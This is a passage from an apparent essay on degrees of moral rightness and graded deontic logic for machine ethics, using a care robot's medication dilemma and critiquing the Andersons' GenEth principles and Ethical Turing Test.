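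The same formula gives a seriousness of 10.5 for killing one person to save nineteen. Saving a twentieth person would make the killing permissible, so the seriousness would drop from 10.5 to 0. On the pure gap view, it would drop only from 1 to 0. A designer who fits a smooth curve to acceptability scores therefore rules out Hurka's mixed view, perhaps without noticing. Hurka considers the pure gap view defensible and doesn't claim to have a decisive argument against it.

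This reading subtracts strengths, which requires at least an interval scale, and Hurka thinks the two views even need meaningful ratios. He argues that rough ratios are available because the duty not to murder is surely more than ten times as strong as the duty to keep a promise. Some theories do not provide even rough ratios. On a straightforward reading of Kant, a lying promise either contradicts itself when everyone makes it or does not, so a lying promise about lunch is as serious as murder, which Hurka counts against the theory.

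Measuring seriousness allows comparisons between acts from different situations. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed another measure, on which one act is more right than another if it would be right, and the other wrong, were they the only two options. As Peterson notes, following Campbell Brown, that definition does not apply to acts from different situations. We cannot use it to show that using a phone while driving a lorry is worse than using one in a cinema. A hospital that wants to compare incidents across wards needs a measure that applies across situations.

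### Better and worse without right and wrong

Another response to the gradualist is to stop calling acts right or wrong at the basic level of the theory. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, notes that the amount of good an act produces is a matter of degree, and argues that consequentialists should evaluate acts only in terms that admit of degrees. On this scalar view, the robot's options range from better to worse, with no point at which they become wrong.

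*Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (Norcross 2025) supports the view with a story in which you are a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total wellbeing they produce. You wake up with a hangover and remember facing two decisions yesterday. A friend talked you into the better of two acts in one of them, but you forget which. In one decision, the better act added 10 units of good and was the best available. In the other, it added 11, but you had already ruled out an act that was better still. As a utilitarian, you should hope your friend succeeded in the second case, even though you would then have done the right thing in neither. Doing the right thing therefore seems to add no value beyond the good the act produces.

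Norcross still allows the word "right" in conversation, where an act counts as right if it is at least as good as some option that the context sets as the standard. Similarly, a man can be tall for a Canadian but not for a professional basketball player. Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, finds this puzzling. If scalar consequentialism rejects every account of rightness, it must reject this one too. If it says only that rightness is not fundamental, one could just as well add the traditional account, on which only the best act is right. Norcross answers that his proposal is about how people use the word, and that there is no single property of rightness for the rival accounts to describe. A scalar system can therefore label options above some cut-off "acceptable", but somebody has to say who set the cut-off and for what purpose.

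A review of Hurka's *British Ethical Theorists from Sidgwick to Ewing* reports his doubt that a theory can firmly recommend an act if it only compares how much of a duty each act is. A firm recommendation, on his view, requires the claim that the act is simply right. The reviewer thinks that comparisons of duties can yield recommendations too. That seems correct for choosing among listed options, since the robot can take the highest-ranked one. Gradualists have a harder task, because they need a further rule for cases where every option is partly wrong, and they disagree about what it should be.

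Norcross also discusses an objection from Elinor Mason, who argues that we can blame people only for ignoring reasons that require them to act. A doctor may leave an adult patient to weigh the reasons for treatment, but must save a child whose parents refuse it. Without such requirements, Mason says, failing to do the best thing is no more blameworthy than being imprudent. Norcross replies that the reasons to save the child are simply far stronger, and that societies do better if they reserve blame for such cases. On this account, blame is a useful practice that does not depend on a separate fact about wrongness.

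Hurka links blame directly to the seriousness of the wrong, but allows that motives, ignorance and duress also affect blame. Neither philosopher would infer blame from a score for how good an outcome is. If C is the best thing anyone could do for the patient and its outcome scores 0.7, nobody is to blame for the score being less than 1.

### Borderline cases

Sometimes a middling number reflects an unclear boundary. Dougherty (2016) imagines a community with no norms about how late a noisy party can go on. Noise at 8 pm is clearly permissible and noise at 3 am is clearly wrong, but there may be no settled answer for midnight. The residents can create one, because midnight parties become acceptable if everyone comes to accept them and everyone knows this. A ward could settle how long the robot may wait before telling a nurse in the same way.

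Other cases do not fit this treatment. Dougherty describes a woman with strong reasons for an abortion, where the foetus is a borderline case of a moral person. If the foetus were clearly not a person, the physician would have to perform the abortion. Because its status is borderline, it is indeterminate whether the abortion is required and indeterminate whether it is impermissible. Reporting its acceptability as 0.5 would mislead a reader who took the number to mean "permissible but not ideal", because the two possible verdicts are "required" and "impermissible".

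Miriam Schoenfield, whom Peterson quotes, describes a series of abortions in which the age of the foetus differs by a day from one case to the next, and some of the cases are borderline. She holds that such vagueness is in the moral facts themselves, so it would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language. Gradualism does not depend on vagueness of this kind, because there could be a sharp line between acts that are entirely right and acts that are somewhat wrong. There would be one, for instance, if an act fell into the middle category whenever the agent's obligations conflicted.

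In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams distinguishes indeterminacy from ordinary uncertainty, in which there is something the agent ought to do but the agent doesn't know what it is. If the robot doesn't know whether the missed dose is dangerous, it can check the patient's record. But no record will settle whether a 30-minute delay is acceptable if the case is borderline, so a robot that treats a 0.7 degree of acceptability as a sign of missing information may keep searching while the patient waits.

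### What to write down before choosing a scale

The designer should first state whether the number describes an outcome, a wrong, an act's overall status, the fit of a word, the system's own confidence or a group of people. The designer should then record what the two ends of the scale mean, and in particular whether any score below 1 counts as wrong. On Hurka's account, every permissible act would score 1 for seriousness, whereas a permissible act can score almost anything for goodness.

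The record should also list which comparisons are legitimate, including whether users can subtract one score from another or compare tonight's patient with last week's. It should list what would change the score, such as new medical facts, a new ward policy or a larger survey, and what users should do at different scores.

For the care robot, an entry might read: "This number is the expected goodness of the outcome for this patient, from 0 (the worst outcome considered) to 1 (the best). Scores can be compared by their differences but not by their ratios. The number does not measure blame, and a low score does not by itself forbid an option." If the hospital also wants to record the system's credence and the share of nurses who approve, these belong in separate fields.

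Jackson's three treatments provide a quick check on the definition. The safe treatment should score highest if the degree measures expected goodness, but 0 if it measures credence that the act is right by the facts. The definition is incomplete until the designer can say which of these scores the system should output.

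## Deontic logics with ranks and degrees

Once the scale is defined, a model still needs rules for reasoning with it. Deontic logic provides these by stating which conclusions about obligation and permission follow from which premises. For example, it addresses whether a care robot that ought to tell the nurse and also ought to remind the patient first ought to do both, and what the robot should do instead if it fails to do the best thing.

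### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic marks some possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go, as ideal. A statement is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, permitted if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none. It follows that anything an obligatory statement logically implies is also obligatory, a principle known as closure, and that a statement and its denial cannot both be obligatory.

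We can treat each of the robot's options as one world and rank them by the earlier equal-weight totals (C 2, D 1, B 0, A −1, E −2), again assuming an interval scale. If only C is ideal, the robot ought to remind the patient and then report to the nurse, and the other four options are all forbidden. The logic does not distinguish D, which is nearly as good as C, from E, which is the worst option. Counting D as ideal too would tie it with C and still leave the other three indistinguishable.

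This becomes a serious problem once somebody has done wrong. Duties that apply only when another duty has been broken are called contrary-to-duty obligations, and the best-known example is James Forrester's gentle murder. Suppose Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Smith does murder Jones, so it seems to follow that he ought to murder Jones gently. Murdering gently implies murdering, so by closure Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first premise.

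*Arguing from facts to duties and conversely* (2002) calls this pattern the paradox of lesser evil and concludes that deontic logic has to give up closure. That blocks the argument, but it is a serious loss, since we also use closure to infer "the robot ought to tell the nurse" from "the robot ought to remind the patient and tell the nurse".

Rewriting the second premise as "it ought to be that, if Smith murders, he murders gently" doesn't help either. Smith doesn't murder in any ideal world, so the rewritten premise is trivially true, but so is "it ought to be that, if Smith murders, he murders brutally".

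### Ranking the worlds that are not ideal

The first repair orders all the worlds from better to worse and makes obligation conditional. Bengt Hansson proposed a logic of this kind in 1969, and David Lewis and others developed it. It is called dyadic because its obligation operator takes two statements. O(q/p), read "given p, it ought to be that q", is true when q holds in all the best of the worlds where p holds.

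In Smith's case, the worlds without a murder are best, those with a gentle murder come next, and those with a brutal murder are worst. The best worlds overall contain no murder, so Smith ought not to murder. Among the worlds with a murder, the best are those where it is gentle, so given that he murders, he ought to do it gently. Both statements are true and they don't conflict.

The same rule gives the robot a series of fallback duties. If the call system is down and the robot cannot tell the nurse, only A, B and E remain, and it ought to choose B, the reminder. If the patient is also asleep and can't be reminded, the robot ought to choose A and record the refusal. The logic now distinguishes A from E, which standard deontic logic could not do.

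The drawback of this repair is that we can no longer combine "given a murder, it ought to be gentle" with the fact of a murder to conclude that Smith ought, without qualification, to murder gently, because that would bring the contradiction back. In *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan (2000) also order worlds by their degree of ideality, and they argue that some examples need two obligation operators with different rules of inference. In their system, using one rule can block the later use of another. *A dyadic operator for the gradation of desirability* instead places the worlds on a single line and borrows the structure of "until" from temporal logic. It also represents Forrester's case without inconsistency.

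These rules have been hard to get right. José Carmo and Andrew Jones published a series of axiom systems for conditional obligation between 1997 and 2022. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) shows that three of their axioms lead to an absurd result about exam grades. We can restate the argument with the robot's four best options, C, D, B and A, in that order.

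1. Given C or D, it ought to be C. Given B or A, it ought to be B.
2. So in each of those two situations, it ought to be "C or B".
3. So given any of the four, it ought to be "C or B".
4. An obligation survives when the options narrow, as long as it can still be met. So given D, B or A, it ought to be "C or B".
5. C is no longer available, so it ought to be B.

The robot would have to choose B even though D is available and better. The best-worlds rule avoids this because it rejects step 4. With C gone, the best remaining option is D, which does not satisfy "C or B".

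Kjos-Hanssen also proved, and checked in the proof assistant Lean, that the strongest version of the 1997 system has almost no interesting models. Any model with a real obligation has a single forbidden world, and the only duty is to avoid it. This version therefore can't rank second-best choices, which the system was meant to handle.

### The least one can do

An ordering of worlds also allows for finer kinds of permission. In ordinary moral language, people distinguish what you must do, what you ought to do and the least you can do. They also recognise supererogatory acts, which are good but go beyond duty. Two chapters in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Clayton Peterson and colleagues, 2023), a volume of conference papers, model these distinctions in different ways.

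McNamara's chapter builds on a framework called Doing Well Enough, which ranks the acceptable worlds. In one example, you have to give a colleague some delicate information. You can acceptably do it in person, by phone or by email, in decreasing order of value. You must pass on the information, because you do so in every acceptable world. You ought to do it in person, because you do so in the best acceptable worlds. The least you can do is send an email. Phoning and visiting are both beyond the call of duty, meaning that they are permitted but do not happen in the lowest-ranked acceptable worlds.

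If a ward accepted any total of at least 0, B would be the least the robot could do, C would be what it ought to do, and telling the nurse would be supererogatory. Most wards would presumably want reporting a missed dose to be a duty, so they would have to set the limit at 1, which would make D the least the robot could do.

The original definition of "beyond the call" was too broad. Suppose Tiny Tim is trapped in a burning building, the least you can do is go for help, and rescuing him is beyond the call. The definition then also counts "you rescue Tim or fan the flames" as beyond the call, because it is permitted (you could satisfy it by rescuing him) and false when you do the minimum. McNamara's new definitions require every way of making the statement true to be better than the minimum. They exclude this statement because fanning the flames is not better than going for help.

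A harder problem arises if every option above a fixed limit is acceptable. The chapter by Knoks and Streit discusses a version of Horton's puzzle in which Alice and Bob are trapped in a collapsing building, and you will lose your legs whether you save one of them or both. As before, saving nobody seems permissible and saving exactly one seems wrong, although saving one is better than saving nobody. These judgments can't all be true if there is such a limit.

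Knoks and Streit's solution starts from reasons instead of a ranking. Some reasons require you to act, while others only justify not acting. The danger to Alice and the danger to Bob are both requiring reasons. The loss of your legs is only a justifying reason, since it can excuse you from a rescue but doesn't require you to stay away. Their procedure goes through the reasons in every possible order of priority, adding each one if it is consistent with those already accepted.

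In an easier case, you can save one person without harm to yourself but lose your legs if you save both. The procedure produces three consistent sets: save both, save Alice and keep your legs, or save Bob and keep your legs. Somebody is saved in all three, so you must save at least one person. Saving both appears in one set, so you may do that. If we consider only the requiring reasons, you ought to save both. In the harder case, where saving even one person means losing your legs, only two sets remain. If you start with either rescue, you have already lost your legs, so keeping them is no longer a reason against the other rescue. If you start with keeping your legs, you can save nobody. You may therefore save both or neither, but not just one.

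McNamara responds by ranking all the worlds and separately specifying which are acceptable. This drops the principle that any world as good as an acceptable one is also acceptable, so an act can be better than the minimum and still be forbidden. The framework can therefore represent a traditional objection to consequentialism, in which a surgeon could produce the best outcome by killing one patient for organs that would save five others, but must not do so.

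Knoks and Streit anticipate a change like this and object that it shouldn't just write the desired permissions into the description of the case. The objection seems right about explanation, because McNamara's model includes the prohibition on saving exactly one without deriving it from anything. But Knoks and Streit acknowledge that their own model cannot express "the least one can do". On either approach, a score with a single cut-off cannot represent these cases, so a machine's output needs to report permissibility separately from the score.

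### Permissions to do what is better left undone

Supererogatory acts are permitted acts that exceed the minimum. The Mīmāṃsā school of Sanskrit philosophy studied the opposite case, acts that are permitted but better not done. For some two thousand years, its members interpreted the commands in the Vedas, the sacred texts of Hinduism, as a consistent system. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi (2025) translate the school's principles into a formal logic in *Mīmāṃsā on 'better-not' Permissions*.

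In Mīmāṃsā, a permission is always an exception to a more general prohibition or to a duty to refrain, and the permitted act is always one that it would be better not to do. For example, you may not eat at the home of someone who has undergone initiation for a sacrifice until that person has bought Soma, a substance used in the ritual. After that you may eat there, but declining is still preferable. Acts that no rule mentions, which make up most of everyday life, fall outside the system of norms, so they are not "permitted" in this sense.

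Standard deontic logic puts all of these under one label, because it counts anything that isn't forbidden as permitted. It also treats a prohibition as a duty not to do something, but the Mīmāṃsā authors distinguish the two. If lying is prohibited, a liar risks a sanction and honesty earns no reward, whereas honesty does earn a reward if there is a duty not to lie.

To say that a permitted act is "better not done", Ciabattoni and colleagues compare only worlds that are alike in every respect except that act. This is called a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") preference. Suppose a ward forbids the robot to delay reporting a missed dose, but makes an exception when the patient asks for time to think. If every world without a delay ranked above every world with one, a night when the robot reported at once but leaked the patient's records would count as better than a night with a permitted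 delay and no other fault.

An output of "permitted, but better not" would give the nurse more information than "permitted". She would know that a general rule forbids the delay, that an exception applies tonight, and that the robot should not make such delays routine. McNamara's framework has a similar status for acts that are permitted but not the best, though it doesn't require a general rule against them.

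In a separate paper, Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues (2025) replace the usual assumption that an agent may do anything not forbidden with the assumption that it may act only if a permission explicitly or implicitly allows it. They build a preference-based logic to work out what the agent may do in a given situation. Their assumption suits a robot on a hospital ward better, because people may not think to forbid everything it shouldn't do.

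### A number for each obligation

Rankings and statuses do not show how strong an obligation is. Logicians have been trying to add degrees for decades. *Quantificational Entitlements and Relevantoid Deontic Logic* (Peña and Ausín, 1995) already refers to existing systems of fuzzy deontic logic. *Deontic logic for obligations that vary in degrees* (Gustafsson, de Lima and Peterson, 2009) makes a particularly simple proposal. Peterson also defends gradualism about rightness.

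Their rule measures an obligation by how much is lost if it is broken in the best available way. It has two steps. First, rescale the value d(w) of each world so that the worst world gets 0 and the best gets 1:

N(w) = (d(w) − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

If all the worlds are equally good, they all get 1. Then find the best world in which p is false, and subtract its rescaled value from 1:

O(p) = 1 − (the highest N(w) among worlds where p is false)

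If p is not false in any world, O(p) is 1. The robot's totals run from −2 to 2, so we add 2 to each and divide by 4.

| Option | Total | N | Nurse is told | Patient is reminded first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| D | 1 | 0.75 | yes | no |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| A | −1 | 0.25 | no | no |
| E | −2 | 0 | no | no |

The best option in which the nurse is not told is B, with 0.5, so "the nurse is told" is obligatory to degree 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The best option without a reminder is D, with 0.75, so "the patient is reminded first" is obligatory only to degree 0.25. Telling the nurse is the stronger duty because breaking it loses at least two points, while skipping the reminder can lose as little as one.

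Doing both is obligatory to degree 0.25, the smaller of the two degrees. The degree of "p and q" is always the smaller of the two, because "p and q" is false wherever p or q is false. The best of those worlds is the better of the best world without p and the best world without q, and subtracting its value from 1 gives the smaller degree. So the robot can combine two duties without the result being weaker than the weaker duty.

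The rule refines standard deontic logic. A statement gets a degree above 0 exactly when it is true in all the best worlds, which is that logic's test for being obligatory. The bad options all get 0, but we can still compare them by how obligatory it is to avoid each one. Avoiding D has degree 0.25, avoiding B 0.5, avoiding A 0.75 and avoiding E 1.

These numbers depend heavily on the worst option. If we delete E, which should never be chosen because A dominates it, the totals run only from −1 to 2. B's rescaled value falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The duty to tell the nurse rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because the two-point loss from not telling her is now divided by a range of three points instead of four. The duty to remind the patient rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so it remains half as strong as the duty to tell the nurse. Avoiding A now gets degree 1, although A is no worse than before.

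Degrees can therefore be compared within one case, but a 0.5 tonight and a 0.5 last week may stand for different losses. The rescaling can also conflict with an example that Gustafsson and colleagues use to motivate their theory, in which you are obliged to rescue people from a sinking ship when doing so is easy and safe, and obliged to a lower degree when it is difficult and dangerous. If the only options are to rescue them or not, the better one gets 1 and the worse one gets 0, however small the difference between them. The duty to rescue then has degree 1 in both situations. The degrees can differ as intended only if a third option sets the bottom of the scale.

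In *Om konsekventialism med grader av fel*, Gustafsson (2012) defends a modified version of Björn Eriksson's consequentialism, in which how wrong an act is depends on how hard it would have been to do something better.

### Duties that conflict

Under the 2009 rule, if p is obligatory to any degree, its denial is obligatory to degree 0, which rules out moral dilemmas. For cases where values can't be reduced to a single total, Gustafsson and colleagues rescale each value separately, apply the rule to each, and take the highest result as the statement's degree of obligation. The robot's rescaled scores are as follows.

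| Option | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On preventing harm, the best option in which the nurse isn't told is B, which scores 0.25, so telling her is obligatory to degree 0.75. The degree for telling her is 0.33 on benefit and 0 on autonomy. On autonomy, the best option in which she is told is C, which scores 0.5, so not telling her is obligatory to degree 0.5. Both duties appear in the output, whereas a single total would show only the first.

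As a result, we can no longer infer a combined duty from two separate ones. The robot can't be obliged both to tell the nurse and not to tell her, and the rule correctly gives that contradiction degree 0. But the inference also fails for compatible duties. "The robot does not call the nurse at once" excludes only D, the worst option for autonomy, so it has degree 1. "The nurse is told" has degree 0.75. Option C satisfies both, yet their conjunction has degree 0, because on each value taken alone some other option is at least as good as C. A robot using this version would derive both duties but have no reason to prefer C, the only option that fulfils both. This version can therefore describe a dilemma, but it needs a separate method for finding a compromise.

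### Why a degree of obligation is not a probability

Probabilities also run from 0 to 1, and Gustafsson and colleagues note that the principles of standard deontic logic for obligation follow from those of probability. But treating degrees of obligation as probabilities causes problems, because the probabilities of a statement and its denial must add up to 1. If telling the nurse were obligatory to degree 0.5, not telling her would be equally obligatory. The colour of the robot's status light makes no difference to anyone, but either "the light is green" or "the light is not green" would have to be obligatory to degree 0.5 or more. The 2009 rule gives both statements degree 0, as long as the best outcome is possible with either colour.

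Conditional obligations also cause a problem. The probability of p given q is the probability of both divided by the probability of q. Suppose the robot doesn't tell the nurse, and we want to know how strongly it then ought to remind the patient. Under the single-total version of the rule, "the nurse is not told" has degree 0, so the formula divides by zero. The same happens with every contrary-to-duty obligation, since the condition is always a breach of duty. Gustafsson and colleagues instead rescale the values within the worlds where the condition holds. Among A, B and E, the values become 0.5, 1 and 0, and the best option without a reminder is A. The duty to remind the patient therefore has degree 0.5, twice its unconditional strength.

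### Grading the norm instead of the obligation

Probability is more useful for expressing how likely it is that a duty exists. In *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics* (2008), Dellunde and Godo keep every obligation either true or false and attach a separate number to the norm. In one version, the number is the probability that the obligation holds. In the other, it is a necessity degree, which they mainly interpret as the norm's priority. The necessity degree of a conjunction is the smaller of its parts' degrees.

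The priority version can resolve conflicts. Suppose a company has a norm that premium customers get a discount and another that customers with special orders do not. John is a premium customer with a special order, so in standard deontic logic the two norms contradict each other. If the first norm has priority 0.4 and the second 0.8, the contradiction follows to degree 0.4, the priority of the weaker norm. Dellunde and Godo accept only conclusions that follow to a higher degree than the contradiction does. "John must not get the discount" follows to degree 0.8, so it is accepted. Only the order of the priorities matters, so 0.1 and 0.2 would give the same answer.

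Their example of the probability version is less successful. A disabled shopper chooses between two supermarkets by comparing how likely each is to have an accessible entrance and reserved parking spaces that other people leave free. Dellunde and Godo represent this with a number that, by their own definition, measures how likely it is that these things are obligatory. But a shopper can be certain that a parking rule exists and also know that everyone ignores it. The shopper needs the probability that people comply, which Dellunde and Godo's language cannot express because it attaches probabilities only to statements about obligations.

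The necessity version has the same mathematical form as the 2009 rule. A standard way to construct a necessity degree is to give each world a degree of possibility, find the most possible world in which the statement is false, and subtract its degree from 1. Gustafsson and colleagues do this with rescaled moral value in place of possibility. But a priority of 0.5 only places a norm above some norms and below others, whereas an obligation of degree 0.5 means that the best world in which it is broken lies halfway in value between the worst and best worlds. A user therefore needs to know which system produced a number, even if both systems give the same number and follow the same rule for "and".

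### A common framework

With so many options, it is hard to know which logic to choose. Fermüller's *A Logical Framework for Graded Deontic Reasoning* describes a project, announced in 2025, that aims to compare these logics systematically instead of studying them one at a time. Fermüller starts from the idea that norms against killing children, telling lies and being rude do not all seem true to the same degree.

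One basic choice is how to get from degrees of goodness to statements about what ought to be. A logic can use a cut-off, so that "the nurse ought to be told" is simply true if telling her is good enough, as in Lassiter's account of "ought". Or it can make the statement true to the degree that telling her is good.

The second approach could give different results from the 2009 rule. Fermüller lists for discussion the principle that the goodness of "p or q" lies between that of p and that of q. Degrees of obligation don't follow this principle. "The nurse is told or the patient is reminded" is false only in A and E, so the 2009 rule gives it 0.75, more than it gives either part. This makes sense for obligation, since breaking the weaker demand is harder to excuse, but it would be odd to call the vaguer outcome better than both of the outcomes it covers.

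Fermüller proposes using semantic games to choose among the many logics with degrees of truth. In these games, players break a complex statement down into simple ones and then evaluate the risk of having asserted those. Plans for the project also include combining goodness with uncertainty, starting from Dellunde and Godo's work, and studying how to aggregate many people's graded opinions.

Another planned application is to the gentle murder example. Once Smith has decided to murder, no outcome satisfies every norm, but a gentle murder breaks only the norm against murder, while a brutal one also breaks the norm that any murder be gentle. Fermüller suggests grading situations by how well they can still be resolved under a given set of norms. The care robot would then grade its situation as well as each option, so the nurse could tell whether the best option on a given night was good or all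 the options were bad.

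## Scoring actions against duties and learning from cases

Deontic logics take the value of each option as given, so someone still has to supply those values and decide which duty takes precedence when several conflict. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson developed a method for doing both. Each action gets a whole number for every duty, showing how far it satisfies or violates that duty. A program then uses ethicists' verdicts on particular cases to learn which differences between actions matter.

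The method starts from W. D. Ross's theory of competing ("prima facie") duties. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, note that the theory's defenders give no general rule for settling conflicts because they think it is intuitively obvious in each case which duty should prevail. A robot has no such intuitions, so the Andersons try to infer the missing rule from cases on which ethicists agree.

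An early version, MedEthEx (2006), handled a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to respect autonomy, avoid harm and do good. Its successor, GenEth, can work in any domain for which ethicists supply cases.

### From actions to differences

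*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) illustrates the program with a car that can take control from its driver. The car has five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Each action gets a positive score for a duty it satisfies and a negative score for one it violates.

In case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. With the duties in the order above, the scores are (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) for taking control and (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) for leaving the driver in control. The actions differ only on autonomy, and the ethicist prefers to leave the driver in control.

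GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one, which gives (0, 0, 2, 0, 0). This is a positive case, an example of differences that make the first action preferable. Reversing the subtraction gives the negative case, (0, 0, −2, 0, 0). The table shows the positive version of all six driving cases.

| Case | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
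|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of lane, nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
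| 6. Driver has not begun to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Subtracting scores assumes that each duty is measured on an interval scale, but GenEth never adds points of harm to points of autonomy, so the duties don't need a common unit.

### Learning the principle

GenEth outputs a principle made up of one or more clauses. Each clause sets a minimum for some of the differences. One action counts as preferable to another if the differences between them meet every minimum in at least one clause.

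GenEth starts with minimums so low that every case passes, including the negative ones. It then raises the minimums until no negative case passes. If this also excludes a positive case, GenEth adds another clause to cover that case.

Case 1 involves only the duties about collisions, lane and autonomy. Each difference can range from −2 to 2, so the starting minimums are (−2, −2, −2). Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 excludes the negative case and keeps the positive one. The principle after case 1 is therefore "autonomy difference at least −1".

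This principle gets case 2 wrong, because taking control there loses two points of autonomy. GenEth starts again with both cases. Minimums of −1 for lane and for autonomy exclude both negative cases, but they also exclude the positive version of case 2. A new clause with a minimum of 1 for lane lets it back in. The principle after case 2 is:

- lane at least 1; or
- lane at least −1 and autonomy at least −1.

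Case 3 adds the duties about speed and harm, but the existing principle gives the right answer. Case 4 adds the clause "collision at least 1" and puts a minimum of −3 for harm into the clause that mentions autonomy.

The four-case principle would make a terrible choice in case 6, although Anderson and Anderson do not work this out. Leaving the driver in control is two points worse on harm, which a minimum of −3 allows, and two points better on autonomy. The principle therefore prefers not to intervene, even though the car is about to hit somebody. Training on all six cases corrects this and gives:

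- lane at least 1; or
- collision at least 1; or
- harm at least 1; or
- speed at least 1 and harm at least −1; or
- lane, autonomy, speed and harm all at least −1.

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might face. Suppose the driver swerves out of lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the system would keep the car in lane and hit the pedestrian if it took control. A higher harm score means better prevention of harm. The principle counts taking control as preferable because it scores higher on staying in lane, but also counts leaving the driver in control as preferable because it scores higher on harm. It therefore treats the two actions as equally good.

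The Andersons use clauses because they had earlier proved that fixed weights cannot capture the relationships between duties. But these six cases don't require clauses, because weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2, in the order of the table's columns, give the better action a higher total in every case.

### When two verdicts contradict each other

If ethicists give opposite verdicts on two cases with the same scores, no principle can fit both. Either one verdict is mistaken or the scores leave out a relevant difference. When GenEth finds such a contradiction, it prompts the ethicist to widen the scale or add a feature.

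Suppose speed scores run only from −1 to 1. Ethicists want the car to take control from a driver who is far over the limit, but not from one who is slightly over. In both cases the differences for taking control are (0, 0, −2, 2, 0), so the same row has to be both a positive and a negative case. A scale from −2 to 2, which Case 5 uses, removes the contradiction because the speed difference for the faster driver can then be 4.

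Sometimes we have to add a duty to distinguish two cases. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital may be going exactly as fast as one who is showing off. The two would get the same speed score on even the finest scale, but they would score differently on a duty to prevent harm to people.

Such repairs may be too easy, because scoring a difference between two cases can make almost any two verdicts consistent. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show that the difference is morally relevant. If the ethicist's original verdict was biased, a new feature could preserve the bias.

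### Can the principle sort a list?

Anderson and Anderson say that a principle defines a transitive relation, which can sort actions into ordered classes of equally preferable actions. Transitivity means that if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.

The principle from case 1 is not transitive. Anderson and Anderson do not report this, but it follows from their definitions. Let P, Q and R be actions that differ only on autonomy, scoring −1, 0 and 1 respectively.

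| Comparison | Autonomy difference | At least −1? |
|---|---|---|
| P with Q | −1 | yes |
| Q with R | −1 | yes |
| P with R | −2 | no |

All three comparisons pass in the opposite direction. So P ties with Q, and Q ties with R, but R is better than P. Ordered classes cannot represent this, because Q would have to share a class with both P and R.

This could change what a robot does. A simple sorting routine might compare neighbours and swap them only if the one in front fails the test against the one behind. Given the list P, Q, R, it makes no swaps and leaves P on top, although P is the worst for autonomy. Given R, Q, P, it leaves R on top.

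The failure occurs because GenEth selects the most general principle. It stops raising the minimum as soon as the rule excludes the negative case, which leaves a tolerance of one point. A minimum of 0 would also have excluded the negative case and made the rule transitive.

More cases do not solve the problem. The six-case principle still accepts a one-point loss of autonomy, so it gives the same result for P, Q and R. The 2015 paper repeats the claim of transitivity, though it also calls the ordering a partial order. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, leave out the word "transitive" but still describe ordered classes. They also give a principle for medication reminders, which compares notifying an overseer with not notifying:

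- harm at least 1; or
- benefit at least 3; or
- harm at least −1, benefit at least −3 and autonomy at least −1.

Applying this principle to the care robot's five options goes beyond its intended use, partly because the Andersons' scores for harm and autonomy run only from −1 to 1. In the robot's table, C (remind, then report) and D (call now) tie for best, and A, B and E tie for worst. A dominates E but still ties with it because the principle allows E's one-point loss of benefit.

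Even these classes depend on a single score. If an ethicist lowers C's score for preventing harm from +1 to 0, C ties with B and B ties with A, but C is better than A. GenEth's learning procedure doesn't rule this out because it tests its minimums only against the training cases. A designer who wants to sort several actions should test every set of three first.

### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate the learned principles, Anderson and Anderson adapted Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Their Ethical Turing Test compared the program's choice in a dilemma with ethicists' choices. It had 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases.

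Five ethicists took the test, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. One of the five had worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions, so 95 of their 112 answers (85%) matched. All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 of the 28 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11. Refused treatment, the domain closest to the care robot's dilemma, drew the most disagreement.

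The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the principles work on new cases. GenEth only accepts a principle that gets every training case right, so on questions taken from those cases, the test measures whether other ethicists share the original verdicts. Only about 11 questions were new, including two about driving, and the 88% figure combines them with the rest. A three-to-two majority could also become a tie if the project's own ethicist were excluded.

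Anderson and Anderson think they could improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That might raise agreement, but it would also steer the ethicists towards the program's description of each case. If that description leaves out something important, the test would be less likely to reveal the omission.

The test also covers only GenEth's dilemmas, which have two possible actions, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a principle can sort three or more.

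### A robot that sorts several actions

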